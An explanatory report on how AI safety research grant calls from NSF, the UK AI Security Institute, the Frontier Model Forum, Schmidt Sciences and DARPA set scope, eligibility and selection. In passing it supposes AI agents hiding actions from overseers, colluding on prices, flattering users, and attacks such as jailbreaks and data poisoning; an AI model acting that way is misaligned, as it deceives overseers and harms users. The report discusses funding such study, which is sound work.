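# How government and industry-consortium grant calls for AI safety research are structured

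## How a research grant call works, and which calls are compared

AI safety research is the study of how artificial intelligence systems can cause harm and how people can prevent it. The companies that build these systems do part of this research themselves. Universities, non-profits and small firms do much of the rest, and most of them need outside funding. That funding is often a grant, which they usually get by responding to a grant call.

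A grant call is a funder's public invitation to apply for research money. American agencies tend to call it a "solicitation" and foundations a "request for proposals". In the call, the funder sets out what it will pay for, who may apply and how it will pick the winners.

This report compares calls from five funders. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is a federal agency that pays for basic research, mostly at universities. The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and also funds outside researchers. It leads the Alignment Project, a coalition of governments, companies and charities with a joint call. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, manages the AI Safety Fund. "Frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Schmidt Sciences, the philanthropy of Eric and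 Wendy Schmidt, is neither a government nor a consortium, but it is included because it runs a large call of its own and has put money into two of the others.

Anthropic, Microsoft, OpenAI and Schmidt Sciences are among the backers listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* and also belong to the coalition described in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. A funder can evidently support a narrow call and a broad one at the same time, so the different designs don't necessarily reflect rival opinions.

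### Grants, gifts, contracts and investments

A gift leaves the researcher free to spend the money as they like. Under a contract, a buyer agrees to pay for a specified product or service and can refuse to pay if it isn't delivered. An equity investor buys a share of a company and hopes to profit from its growth.

A grant falls between a gift and a contract. The funder pays for an agreed piece of work and sets conditions on spending and reporting, but a grantee whose research fails despite an honest effort is not normally in breach. The funder takes no ownership stake in the organisation. It may give some of its support in kind, for example as computing time, which can be very valuable to a university group that wants to run experiments on large models.

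In practice, grants are not always clearly separated from contracts and investment. The UK government listed the Challenge Fund, an AI Security Institute grant programme, on its website for public contracts. The Contracts Finder (2025) entry gives the contract type as "Not applicable" and the procedure as "Other: GRANT". The Alignment Project offers venture capital from private investors alongside its grants. A start-up with a commercial alignment product could in principle seek either, but only the investment would require it to give up part of its ownership.

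### From the call to the money

The Alignment Project's first round shows the usual order of events. According to the AI Security Institute's listing, *The Alignment Project*, the institute opened applications on 30 July 2025, scheduled a webinar for 11 August and took clarification questions until 13 August. Applicants had until 10 September, six weeks in all, to send an eligibility statement and an expression of interest (a short first-stage application).

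The institute planned to answer a week later. Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks, until 15 October, to write a full proposal and a budget. Each worked with a research sponsor, a staff scientist at the institute who helped refine the proposal. Decisions were due between 5 and 19 November. Successful applicants would then sign a funding agreement and have a first project meeting within two weeks of signing.

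The UK government publicly announced the first grants on 20 February 2026, three months after the last planned decision date. The announcement came as an international AI summit closed, so the winners may well have known earlier.

The host organisation, rather than the researcher, usually signs. The host is the legal body that receives the money on the researcher's behalf and answers for how they spend it, in most cases a university. Hosts set their own, earlier deadlines so that they have time to check a budget before committing to it. Schmidt Sciences took proposals until 17 May 2026. The University at Albany set a deadline of 8 May in its *Science of Trustworthy AI* notice and asked its researchers to request a research administrator. Tel Aviv University set an internal deadline of 10 May in its *2026 Science of Trustworthy AI RFP*.

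The host's budget covers direct and indirect costs. Direct costs are salaries, equipment, travel and whatever else the project itself uses. Indirect costs are overheads the host would have anyway, such as rent and administration, and the host normally adds them as a percentage of direct costs. If a project's direct costs are $500,000, the funder pays $550,000 with indirect costs at 10% and $750,000 with indirect costs at 50%.

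Schmidt Sciences caps indirect costs at 10%. NSF set no special limit in a research computing call from the same years as its AI safety call. A low cap leaves more of the grant for research, but the host institution must cover the rest of its overheads from other sources. A host that cannot do so has a reason to discourage the application.

The funder then pays the grantee, often later than a newcomer would expect. The AI Security Institute first planned to pay Challenge Fund grantees when their projects ended, but it switched to monthly payments in arrears after applicants gave feedback, according to its *New updates to the AISI Challenge Fund*. The grantee therefore spends first and the funder repays. Each payment also depends on reports against milestones, which makes the grant a little more like a contract.

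### Three controls

A funder can influence what researchers study at three points in this process.

Scope is the list of topics and kinds of work that the funder says it will and will not pay for. It can be firm or soft. On its *Grants* page, the AI Security Institute named areas of particular interest for the Challenge Fund but also welcomed proposals on other topics in safe and secure AI. Areas like these, which the funder favours without excluding others, are priority areas.

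Eligibility is the conditions a person or organisation must meet before the funder judges the proposal on its merits. Funders commonly ask what kind of body the applicant is and where it is based. These conditions also affect the research. A call that admits only universities will attract proposals on problems that suit doctoral students and journals, whatever its scope.

In the selection stage, the funder chooses among the remaining proposals. Most funders rely at least partly on merit review, in which outside experts score proposals against published criteria. NSF's two standing criteria are intellectual merit, roughly what the work would add to knowledge, and broader impacts, its benefit to society. *Foundations of Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Assessment of Learning-enabled Systems*, Augusta University's record of a $270,913 award from the NSF safety call, includes NSF's statement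 that the project met both criteria.

The AI Security Institute's first programme, the Systemic Safety Grants, drew more than 300 applications, according to the institute's *Strengthening AI resilience*. Over 150 external reviewers cut these to 82, which a panel of experts then assessed for merit and potential impact. The institute made the final choice of 20, fewer than 7% of the applications.

The AI Safety Fund selected 11 grantees from more than 100 proposals in its latest round, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. When a funder accepts so few proposals, the reviewers' taste can lead to a narrow set of projects even if the call's scope is very broad. The funder can turn down a third good proposal on the same subject only if it keeps the final choice instead of simply following the reviewers' ranking.

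Published criteria, like scope, can limit what a call funds. Schmidt Sciences treats new tests of AI systems as in scope, but warns that proposals for them tend to be rejected if they lack a credible argument that the test measures what it should.

Funders also choose between one-stage and two-stage calls. In a one-stage call, every applicant sends a full proposal, as applicants to Schmidt Sciences did. In a two-stage call, the funder reads short submissions first and then invites a few full proposals. The Alignment Project, the Challenge Fund and an NSF programme on the security of open-source software have all used two stages.

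Two-stage calls waste less of applicants' effort. Suppose 300 teams apply, a full proposal takes 20 working days and an expression of interest takes two. A one-stage call would take the teams 6,000 days in total, while a two-stage call that invites 80 full proposals would take 2,200. The drawback is that the funder rejects 220 teams after reading only a few pages from each, which puts unfamiliar ideas that need more explanation at a disadvantage. Where a research sponsor helps rewrite the invited proposals, as at the institute, the funder can also influence the choice of problem again, well after it publicly fixed the scope.

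### From open to targeted

Grant calls range from open calls, which set a broad field and let applicants choose the problem, to targeted calls, which name particular problems.

Suppose a funder publishes a call for research on "safe AI" and says no more than that. Four teams apply:

- a team that wants to prove mathematically that the software in a car's brakes cannot fail
- a team that studies how AI trading agents learn to collude (an agent is an AI system that carries out tasks on its own)
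- a team that looks inside neural networks for signs of deception
- a team that wants to build a monitor, which would read the log of an agent's actions and flag sabotage.

All four are in scope. The funder then narrows the call to the safety of AI agents, and the brakes team drops out. When the funder narrows it again, to detecting an agent that hides its actions from the people in charge of it, the collusion team must drop out or rewrite its proposal. Finally, the funder asks for a monitor that works from logs alone, without access to the network's internals, and requires the team to test it on a public set of logs within twelve months. Only one team is left, and the call is now almost like an order to a supplier.

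The call changed gradually from open to targeted. Each step took a decision away from the applicants: first the kind of system, then the problem, then the method and the test. Each step also made a mistake by the funder more damaging. If logs turn out to reveal very little about deception, the open call would still have funded three other lines of work.

Real calls fall at different points on the scale. One of the Alignment Project's priority questions is how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions. This specifies a problem but leaves the method open, so it belongs somewhere around the middle. The Frontier Model Forum has reserved the rest of the AI Safety Fund for "narrowly-scoped research projects" on urgent bottlenecks, which is much nearer the targeted end.

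### The calls compared

The table has six rows because the AI Security Institute ran two calls of its own before the Alignment Project. A dash means the funder's programme page has no figure.

| Funder and call | Launch | Total money | Largest award | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | February 2023 | $20 million | — | Archived; last deadline 16 January 2024 |
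| UK AI Security Institute, Systemic Safety Grants | May 2024 (announcement) | At most £4 million, over 20 awards | £200,000 | Closed |
| UK AI Security Institute, Challenge Fund | March 2025 | £5 million | £200,000 | Closed 1 August 2025 |
| Alignment Project coalition | July 2025 | £15 million at launch; over £27 million in awards | £1 million | Closed; similar programme unlikely in 2026 |
| Frontier Model Forum, AI Safety Fund | October 2023 | Over $10 million | — | No open call; remainder for narrow projects |
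| Schmidt Sciences, Science of Trustworthy AI | February 2026 | — | $5 million or more | Closed 17 May 2026 |

Most of these figures come from the funders, but the NSF total comes from HigherGov's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a copy of the federal grant record. The Challenge Fund total comes from Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, and the opening date of the Schmidt call comes from Granted AI, a grant aggregator. Some of NSF's money was private, because Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder, recommended a $5 million grant to the agency to pass on to researchers.

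As far as the funders' own pages show, none of the six calls was open to new applicants in early December 2026. In February 2026, the UK government promised a second Alignment Project round for that summer. The project's website, the AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, has since replaced that promise with a notice that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to run other academic grants. Schmidt Sciences promised decisions on its call by summer 2026, but the news list on its home page, *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations*, runs to 28 October and includes no awards from the call.

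### Who should choose the problem?

The funders disagree, in effect, about who knows best what needs studying. The argument for letting applicants choose what to study is that they know which problems they can make progress on, and that nobody yet knows which approach to AI safety will work. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, made roughly this argument when the company joined the Alignment Project, saying that the field needs independent teams to test different assumptions.

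One argument for having the funder choose the research problem is that researchers may well choose work they can publish or were going to do anyway, in which case the grant changes very little. The AI Security Institute addresses this concern by asking Challenge Fund applicants for research that would not happen without the money. A funder that works closely with AI developers may also know about a gap that outsiders cannot see. The strength of the argument depends largely on how good the funder's information is and whether researchers would have found the same problem without a prompt.

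A government body has to justify its choices to unsuccessful applicants, and it may find a broad call with outside reviewers easier to defend than a precise one. That can't fully explain how public calls are written, because some public bodies do publish precise ones. For example, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency took proposals in autumn 2026 for cybersecurity work within a single programme, Safeguarded AI, with a first cut-off on 31 October, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *Safeguarded AI* page. The agency expected to fund only a small number of projects and kept the right to fund none.

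## The US National Science Foundation sets a standard of proof and lets reviewers choose

NSF let applicants to its AI safety call choose the problem, but it told them what would count as evidence that a system is safe. It published the call, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems (solicitation NSF 23-562), on 27 February 2023. A team could study a drone, a hospital's diagnostic software or a trading program, and it could use mathematical proof, experiments or both. Every team had to define "safe" precisely for its system and explain how it would show that the system met the definition.

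### Why a science agency might fix the standard

NSF pays for research that other people will use later, often in ways its staff can't foresee. Grants under this call could last up to four years, long enough for several generations of AI models to replace one another. A list of urgent topics written in 2023 might have been out of date before the first results came in. A standard of proof should stay relevant longer, because developers will need to show that their systems are safe, whatever those systems turn out to be.

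Michael Littman, who directed one of the NSF divisions behind the call, told Federal News Network that NSF wanted to apply the safety principles used for bridges and aircraft to software, including software that keeps learning after its release. He called this an outstanding problem and said NSF had put the challenge to the research community.

NSF also thought the usual evidence was too weak. Developers normally score a machine learning model on a fixed set of test examples, which reveals little about how it will behave in conditions the examples don't cover. Checking every possible input is rarely an option, since even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels can take about 10^236 forms. As a compromise, NSF suggested that researchers systematically generate test data from "realistic (yet appropriately pessimistic)" conditions. For a self-driving car, those would include fog, glare and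 a child running into the road as well as an ordinary sunny day.

NSF said it would consider the programme a success if developers could explain informally why a system was safe to deploy in unpredictable surroundings and back up the explanation with rigorous evidence.

### What every proposal had to contain

NSF defined a learning-enabled system as one with embedded machine learning components. Its examples included healthcare, criminal justice, finance and autonomous vehicles, as well as general-purpose systems that others might later adapt to many uses.

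NSF required every proposal to do six things, arranged under four compulsory headings. The table shows these requirements with an invented example, a small robot that delivers parcels on a university campus.

| Heading | What applicants had to do | The delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Describe the parts that learn and give reasons for using them | A neural network finds pedestrians in camera images, because nobody can write rules that cover every pedestrian |
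| Rationale | State in plain English what safety means for the whole system; justify why it is critical | The robot hits a person on fewer than 1 in 1,000 trips; a collision could injure someone |
| Safety Plan | Identify the conditions under which the claim holds; provide a technique for establishing how far the system is safe | Daylight, dry pavement and nobody moving faster than 3 metres per second; a program searches simulated streets for collisions |
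| Validation | Test the technique rigorously, through simulation, prototypes and work with an actual system | Many thousands of simulated trips, then 3,000 trips by a real robot on a closed course |

The safety claim had to be "end-to-end", meaning it had to cover the whole robot and not only its neural network. A network that misses 1% of pedestrians in single images may still be good enough if the robot takes ten images a second, but even a more accurate network may not make the robot safe if its brakes are slow.

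A mathematical claim also had to account for error bounds. Suppose the robot in the example has a true collision rate of 1 in 1,000, so it just fails to meet the claim. It would still have a 37% chance of completing 1,000 trips without a collision (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). Over 3,000 trips, the chance falls to about 5%. The team therefore needs about 3,000 trips without a collision to make its claim with 95% confidence.

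NSF offered two sizes of award:

- Foundation projects could cost up to $800,000 and last up to three years.
- Synergy projects could cost from $800,001 to $1.5 million and last up to four years, but had to include experiments on an actual learning-enabled system.

NSF set two deadlines, in May 2023 and January 2024, and planned to fund up to five Foundation and four Synergy projects each time. Nine awards at the maximum amount would total $10 million, the budget for each year.

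The robot team asks for $1.2 million, so its project is a Synergy project. Its proposal has all four headings and a plan to test a real robot, so NSF sends it to reviewers. They may still reject it, for example because the method would work only on this one robot and NSF wanted general principles.

If the team dropped the real robot and planned to do everything in simulation, NSF would return the proposal without review, however good the mathematics was. If the team also cut its budget to $800,000, the proposal would reach the reviewers. It would probably score badly on validation, because NSF expected even the smaller projects to involve an actual system, if only a scaled-down one. NSF also returned proposals of either size without review if they lacked one of the four headings.

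### What the exclusions kept out

NSF excluded proposals that would increase safety mainly as a by-product of better performance on ordinary measures such as accuracy. For example, improving a pedestrian detector from 98% to 99% accuracy would halve its errors and quite possibly save lives, but car makers already have good reasons to pay for such work. Almost anyone in machine learning could also describe their research as improving safety through better performance, so without the exclusion the programme could easily have become a general fund for machine learning. A study of what the car should do when its detector is unsure would have been in scope.

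NSF excluded projects that "primarily" improved accuracy, so a project could still improve accuracy as long as safety was its main subject. It similarly excluded work on learning-enabled systems that did not also focus on their safety, and new applications of existing methods that ignored matters such as robustness and rare but severe failures.

NSF excluded research on defending against deliberate attacks, such as planting false examples in a system's training data or wording a request so that a chatbot ignores its rules (a "jailbreak"). Researchers could still look for the worst conditions a system might meet by accident. In the first round, for example, NSF funded a University of Virginia project with "adversarial scenarios" in its title, in which the researchers themselves would create rare traffic situations to make self-driving software fail.

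NSF gave no reason in the solicitation for leaving attackers out. It may have wanted to avoid overlap with its other programmes for problems in AI and computer security, which Littman mentioned. Separating attacks from other failures is fairly easy for a delivery robot, which mostly meets people who don't want to crash it, but much harder for a chatbot, because some users will always try to get around its restrictions. A team that wanted to show that a chatbot was safe for the public would have had to leave out one of the main ways it could fail.

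### NSF decided and its partners watched

Three to ten outside experts usually review an NSF proposal. For this call, they applied the agency's two standing criteria and also judged the content of the four compulsory sections. The NSF programme officer who had selected them considered their advice and made a recommendation to a division director, who decided whether to support the award. The experts had a large influence on the choice, but NSF staff could depart from their ranking.

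NSF also spread the money by limiting each investigator to one proposal per deadline and to a leading role in no more than two awards over the life of the programme.

The programme had two private partners, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, a foundation that works closely with Open Philanthropy. They could observe the review process and read the panелs' summaries and the individual reviews, with the reviewers' names removed. NSF would also share the grantees' annual and final reports with them. The partners had no vote on the awards, and their employees could not take part in any proposal, even by writing a letter of support.

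Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million of the planned $20 million. It had strong views on AI risk but gave up control over who received its money. In return, its money was combined with $15 million from NSF, and the grants had the standing of a federal science agency. Applicants also had less reason to write for the donor's tastes. Whether the donation added $20 million to safety research depends on what NSF would otherwise have done with its $15 million, which nobody outside the agency can know.

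If the partners influenced the subject of the research, they must have done so before the call opened. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, described "a year of negotiation" before the announcement and called Open Philanthropy's support essential. NSF wrote in the solicitation that the programme built on the joint goals of all three organisations. The donor could therefore help create the programme and perhaps shape its scope, but after that it had to trust the reviewers and NSF.

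### The awards

NSF put $10.9 million into the first round and listed 11 projects, slightly more of each than it had planned. Projects received just under $1 million on average, often split among several universities. Mallon (December 2023), in *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants*, reported that one robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania took part in two of the projects, one of each grant size.

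NSF does not seem to have published a total for the second round. If it kept to $20 million overall, about $9.1 million was left. CPS-VO, a website for researchers who work on software-controlled machines, lists awards to Purdue University and the Georgia Institute of Technology that run from October 2024 to September 2027.

The public abstract of the Georgia Tech award shows a possible weakness of a standard written in general terms, which is that applicants can learn to repeat the funder's language. The abstract, recorded in CPS-VO's *Improving Safety by Synthesizing Interacting Model-based and Model-free Learning Approaches*, repeats most of a sentence from the solicitation about the limits of fixed test sets, along with other phrases. It promises "high levels of confidence" but names no particular system. The full proposal had 15 pages in which to be specific, but a standard of this kind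 still depends on reviewers to check the substance of what applicants propose.

### Did the wording suit robots better than language models?

The main objection to the programme is that its standard was less neutral than it looked. NSF asked for a precise definition of safety, and engineers who work on robots and control systems have had such definitions for decades. One is "forward invariance", which holds for a set of safe states if a machine that starts in the set always stays in it.

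For a small indoor drone, S could be every position at least 20 centimetres from the ceiling, walls and floor. An engineer who knows the drone's equations of motion can sometimes prove that its controller will never take the drone outside S. A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, has no obvious equivalent of S. The same answer about a drug dose might be harmless to a nurse and dangerous to a frightened parent, and no formula separates harmful sentences from harmless ones.

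NSF grantees later described much the same difficulty in *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (Alur, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025). NSF funded research on "safe" systems of all kinds, but they wrote that control and robotics had been the catalyst for the programme. They considered safety "less well-defined" for applications such as chatbots, and noted that mathematical verification often cannot handle properties that depend on meaning. They also wrote that most of the programme's investigators came from control theory, cyber-physical systems (machines such as cars and power grids that software controls) or formal methods (using mathematics to prove that software behaves as specified).

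The solicitation's wording left room for research on language models. NSF accepted safety claims based on experiments as well as proofs, so a chatbot team could have promised a measured rate of harmful answers under stated conditions. NSF also said that safety might require researchers to inspect "the internal logic of learned models" to find behaviour that outside tests would miss. This fairly describes interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and much of that research is on language models.

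NSF listed "competently achieving unintended objectives", a central worry about advanced AI, among the failures it wanted to prevent. For example, a chatbot that learns from users' ratings may become very good at flattering people when its developers wanted it to help them. The Alignment Forum post described the scope as broad for similar reasons, and NSF funded a Harvard project on safeguards for systems like ChatGPT.

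The reply shows that language model researchers could apply, but they may not have had an equal chance. A chatbot team had to invent a definition of safety and defend it in 15 pages, while a drone team could take one from a textbook. Only two of the 11 first-round projects were clearly about generative AI, which produces text, images or other content. NSF did not publish the rejected proposals, so the low number could equally be because few language model researchers applied. ChatGPT was a few months old in early 2023, and many academic groups had not yet started working on language models.

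### What came after the programme

NSF brought the grantees together in Philadelphia on 26 February 2025 for the workshop that Alur and colleagues described. To widen the group, the organisers also invited specialists in machine learning theory and language models. They assigned one of the four working groups to attacks and defences, a subject NSF had excluded in 2023. The participants discussed jailbreaks, AI agents and how interpretability could help protect language models.

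The workshop participants also argued that government agencies should spend more on academic safety research, because safety is hard to turn into revenue and companies therefore give it a lower priority. The workshop report contains a research agenda but no budget or deadline, and NSF does not seem to have opened a third round.

NSF continued to support some of this research through its general programmes. AI Analytics' *Controlling Generative Models*, a copy of an NSF award record, shows that the agency gave Cornell University $594,753 in 2025 through Robust Intelligence, a long-running programme on the basic methods of AI. NSF's *Artificial Intelligence*, part of its 2026 budget request, lists explainability and robustness among many AI topics. A safety proposal in a general programme has to compete with every other kind of AI research but doesn't have to meet the 2023 standard of evidence.

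In a separate pilot with the US Department of Energy, NSF supported work on safe and trustworthy AI, with aims that included making AI less vulnerable to attacks, according to the Drexel Magazine article *Matthew Stamm and Edward Kim*. The White House held a ceremony for the first group of researchers in May 2024.

The dedicated programme was always a small part of NSF's spending. The agency now spends over $700 million a year on AI, according to its page *Super Intelligence*, named after the term a September 2026 executive order told agencies to use. The $10 million a year for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems would be about 1.4% of that.

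In July 2025 the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which proposed a research programme on AI interpretability, control and resistance to attacks. DARPA, the US military's research agency, would lead the programme with help from NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government body that works on AI testing and standards. NSF soon announced $100 million for AI research institutes that it described as in line with the plan, but the institutes focused on areas such as mental health, new materials and drug development.

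The safety proposal did lead to a call. *AI Forge* (2026) quotes the line from the plan that DARPA is carrying out and lists 15 research challenges. DARPA drew up the list after a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. On 1 June 2026, it published the list and asked universities to describe what they could contribute, and it received nearly 130 responses.

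The rules of the first funding round are on the page *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's website. NSF is a partner in both programmes, but they have little else in common.

| | Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | AI Forge, first round |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of problem | Left to applicants | One of 15 published challenges |
| Attacks by adversaries | Out of scope | One of three main themes |
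| Largest award | $1.5 million over up to four years | $1.5 million over 12 months |
| Written proposal | 15 pages | Five-page abstract, then a live pitch if invited |
| Proposals per university | No limit | One |
| Final choice | NSF | AI Forge Governing Council |

DARPA had first considered larger projects, ranging from $750,000 to $3 million or more, according to *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, a letter from the programme's manager (Marge, 2026).

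DARPA justifies the programme with nearly the same argument as the Philadelphia workshop, that companies neglect problems that bring no immediate profit, but it draws the opposite conclusion about who should define those problems. One challenge concerns continual learning, in which a system keeps learning from new data while it is in use. An attacker could slowly corrupt such a system through the data, but DARPA says the operational benefits "outweigh the risks" and asks researchers to make the method secure. Under the 2023 rules, applicants would have had to justify using a learning component themselves, and a reviewer could have disagreed.

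A targeted list like this can go out of date quickly, so DARPA plans to revise the challenges every six months and hold new funding rounds about as often. The first round has closed, according to GovSignals' *AI Forge Research Forum*. The programme's website lists 129 participating institutions and no active projects.

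## The UK AI Security Institute first searched widely, then named priorities

The UK AI Security Institute specified the subject of research more closely in its second grant call than in its first. In October 2024, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it opened the Systemic Safety Grants and described their scope as "deliberately broad". Less than five months later, under its new name, it launched the Challenge Fund with four priority areas. Unlike NSF, the institute did not hold applicants to a standard of proof.

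### Why the institute began with a wide search

The institute used "systemic AI safety" to mean protecting society and its infrastructure from the risks of AI in use. Hospitals, courts and power grids can each fail in different ways once staff rely on AI, and the people who understand those failures mostly work in those fields. The institute had mainly hired scientists to test AI models. If they had drawn up a list of systemic problems, they would probably have missed some and could not have known which.

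The institute therefore set out to "crowdsource ideas" about the problems AI might cause, how to measure them and which to tackle first, according to its answers for applicants, *Systemic AI Safety Grants*. It also wanted to build a community of researchers, partly by funding "groups we have little awareness of or so far underestimated".

A broad call can attract research on problems the funder hasn't thought of. For example, a hospital pharmacist might notice that doctors check an AI system's summaries carefully for the first month and hardly at all after that. This could be an important finding about how safeguards decay, but a model-testing institute is unlikely to list it as a research priority, so the pharmacist wouldn't apply to a narrower call.

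The grant terms suited a wide search. According to the AI Safety Institute's *Systemic Safety Grants*, the institute planned about 20 "exploratory or proof-of-concept" grants of up to £200,000 over 12 months and welcomed researchers from every field and career stage. Applicants needed only a rough budget at first. Grantees would own what they produced but had to make reasonable efforts to share the results publicly and release any software under an open-source licence. The institute would therefore lose fairly little if a project failed, and people outside the programme could use the successful work.

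The call required researchers to study problems that frontier AI might cause within two to five years. The institute was less interested in highly advanced capabilities that might take much longer to arrive. It listed 15 example research areas, five that cut across society and ten for particular sectors. The questions included how insurers could price rare but enormous catastrophes and whether AI could make several transport systems fail at the same time. The institute said it was sure there were other important problems and invited applications on those too.

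### The line between systemic safety and model safety

The call's firmest limit was on model safety, which the institute already worked on and left out. Model safety means making an AI model itself less dangerous, for example by testing it for harmful capabilities and training it to refuse certain requests.

The AI Safety Institute's *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* uses AI-generated misinformation to illustrate which research was in scope. Finding better ways to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) so that it makes fewer false statements would be out of scope, but studying how people could come to trust legitimate digital content even when AI output is often unreliable would be in scope.

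The second team's work would still be useful if the first team failed, or if it succeeded with one company's model while people kept using others. The same reasoning applies to cyber-attacks. The institute's own scientists tested whether a model could help an attacker. In its launch post, the institute said that systemic research would examine how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to such an attack and how to reduce that vulnerability.

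The distinction works less well for AI agents. If two companies' purchasing agents learn to keep prices high, the cause could be how the companies trained them, how the market works or both. The institute invited research on this kind of collusion, and several winning teams proposed to study how agents compete or cooperate.

At least one award is hard to classify as systemic. The University of Oxford won a grant for "AI and Hard Choices: The Parity Model", and the institute's summary of the awards includes "fundamental improvements to AI decision theory" meant to produce safer and more aligned choices. That sounds much more like improving the AI than preparing society for it. The full proposal may have included a systemic justification that isn't clear from the title. If not, the reviewers seem to have applied the distinction loosely, which may have been sensible in a call intended to find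 ideas the institute hadn't had.

### Outside reviewers, a possible lottery and the final say

The institute's staff could not easily judge proposals on courts, telecoms networks and hospital software. The institute had two public bodies experienced in peer review administer it: the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, which funds university research, and Innovate UK, which supports business innovation. The first-round reviewers came from outside all three organisations.

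The institute also warned applicants that it might use "partial randomisation" to choose which proposals went to the expert panel, so some applicants might win or lose a place by lot. It did not explain the method in its answers to applicants, but funders that use partial lotteries usually let the best proposals through, reject the weakest and draw lots among those in the middle.

With the numbers from this call, a draw could have worked like this. Reviewers read 300 proposals for 82 places. They agree that 40 are excellent and 140 are weak, which leaves 120 proposals for the remaining 42 places. Each of those 120 has a 35% chance of being drawn.

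The argument for a lottery is that reviewers can often recognise very good and very bad proposals but can't reliably rank those in between. Ranking was especially difficult in this call because more than 150 reviewers shared over 300 applications, so any two proposals had probably gone to different people. A 7 out of 10 from a lawyer for a project on judges is not clearly better than a 6 from an engineer for a project on phone networks. Unusual ideas also tend to divide reviewers, which puts them in the middle of the ranking, where a cautious funder would normally reject them. A draw gives them the same chance as a conventional proposal with the same average score.

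Even unreliable scores contain some information, though, and a lottery discards part of it. Applicants may also find it hard to accept that a public body rejected their work by chance. The institute only reserved the option of a lottery, and there is no clear sign that it used one. When it described the selection, it credited the outside reviewers with the shortlist and did not mention a draw.

A lottery could have decided only who reached the second round. The institute based its final choice on the programme's objectives and the recommendations of an expert panel chaired by Siân John, the chief technology officer of the security company NCC Group. It turned down about three in four shortlisted proposals. This discretion meant the institute could assemble a varied set of projects, but it could also return to subjects and people it already knew, which the wide search was meant to avoid.

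The institute, then called the AI Safety Institute, first advertised the programme in May 2024 as *Systemic AI Safety Fast Grants* (2024). It opened applications nearly five months later, after a general election, and scheduled the projects to start on 5 February 2025.

### Twenty pilot projects and no second phase

The winners planned to study a wide range of problems. Carl Macrae at the University of Nottingham proposed ways to investigate AI safety incidents and learn from them. A team at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, would examine how AI-enabled disinformation could lead to public disorder during a security incident. Other grantees would study AI in courtrooms, wearable AI devices that could invade people's privacy, and models that can work out a person's location from a photograph.

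It is hard to tell whether the institute found the unfamiliar groups it was looking for. A university is the first organisation named for 17 of the 20 projects, and Oxford leads three of them. The other three lead organisations are the Alan Turing Institute, the research centre of the Health and Safety Executive (Britain's workplace safety regulator) and Newton's Tree, a health technology company. The list looks fairly conventional for a search open to businesses and civil society, but a university can still include people the institute had never worked with. Queen Mary University of London, for instance, won a grant for research on protecting workers from systemic risks.

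The breadth of the awards also has drawbacks. The institute wanted the grantees to develop a shared understanding of systemic AI safety and required them to attend regular meetings, but a team that studies judges and a team that studies phone networks may have little to compare. Most areas have only one small project, so nobody checks anyone else's results.

The institute had planned to deal with this by giving larger grants later. The first phase was worth £4 million of the £8.5 million total, and the rest was to become available as further phases opened, according to the UK government's *Research programme to ensure UK economy uses AI to grow safely*. One of the institute's main tests of phase one's success was whether it found promising directions for phase two.

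That second phase does not seem to have opened, and the government does not appear to have explained what happened to the other £4.5 million. In August 2025, about halfway through the first projects' scheduled 12 months, the institute encouraged the programme's unsuccessful applicants to apply to the Alignment Project instead.

This weakens the case for the first call more than any flaw in its selection process does. Suppose the team at Newton's Tree finds a good way to oversee a language model in one clinic. Someone then has to pay for a trial in ten hospitals, including some with older computers and fewer staff. The researchers can look for that money elsewhere, but the institute will have no programme to develop the ideas it has learned look promising.

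### Four priority areas in the Challenge Fund

The results of the first projects could not have guided the Challenge Fund's priorities, because the fund opened on 5 March 2025, one month after those projects were due to begin. The institute could have learned something from the 300 applications, but most of its new priorities came from the kind of work that the first call had excluded.

According to UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute launches Challenge Fund*, the fund's guide named four areas: safeguards against misuse, control, alignment (making AI systems' goals and actions match what people intend), and the resilience of systems and infrastructure. Of these, only resilience was clearly part of the Systemic Safety Grants.

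| | Systemic Safety Grants | Challenge Fund |
|---|---|---|
| Applications accepted | 15 October to 26 November 2024 | 5 March to 1 August 2025 |
| Favoured subjects | Any effect of frontier AI on society or infrastructure | Safeguards, control, alignment and societal resilience |
| Work on AI models themselves | Out of scope | In scope |
| Size of award | Up to £200,000 | £50,000 to £200,000 |
| First assessment | Outside reviewers | The institute |
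| Number of applications | Over 300 | Over 100 in the first three months |
| Number of awards | 20 | No published figure |

Naming priorities is much easier to justify in these technical areas than it would have been for courts and hospitals. The institute tests unreleased and newly released models and works with the companies that make them, so its staff can see which safeguards fail and which questions they can't answer with their own tests. An academic without that access could easily spend a year on a weakness that developers have already fixed. The institute also told applicants that it might use their research in its model tests and policy advice, and researchers who hope for that would want to know what it needs.

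The institute still welcomed other topics, so researchers could propose work on any serious problem it had overlooked. This safeguard had little downside, because the institute could turn down off-list proposals that were irrelevant.

The value of that invitation depends on how the institute treated proposals outside the four areas. Teams with such ideas could not tell whether they had the same chance as other applicants or would be funded only if money was left over. Even a short application takes time to write, so some teams probably didn't apply.

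### The research sponsor and the test of need

Each team on the Challenge Fund's shortlist had a research sponsor to help with the full application, as in the Alignment Project. According to the AI Security Institute's *Advancing AI safety and security through grant funding and collaborations*, this stage would typically take four to six weeks, depending on how much the proposal needed to change.

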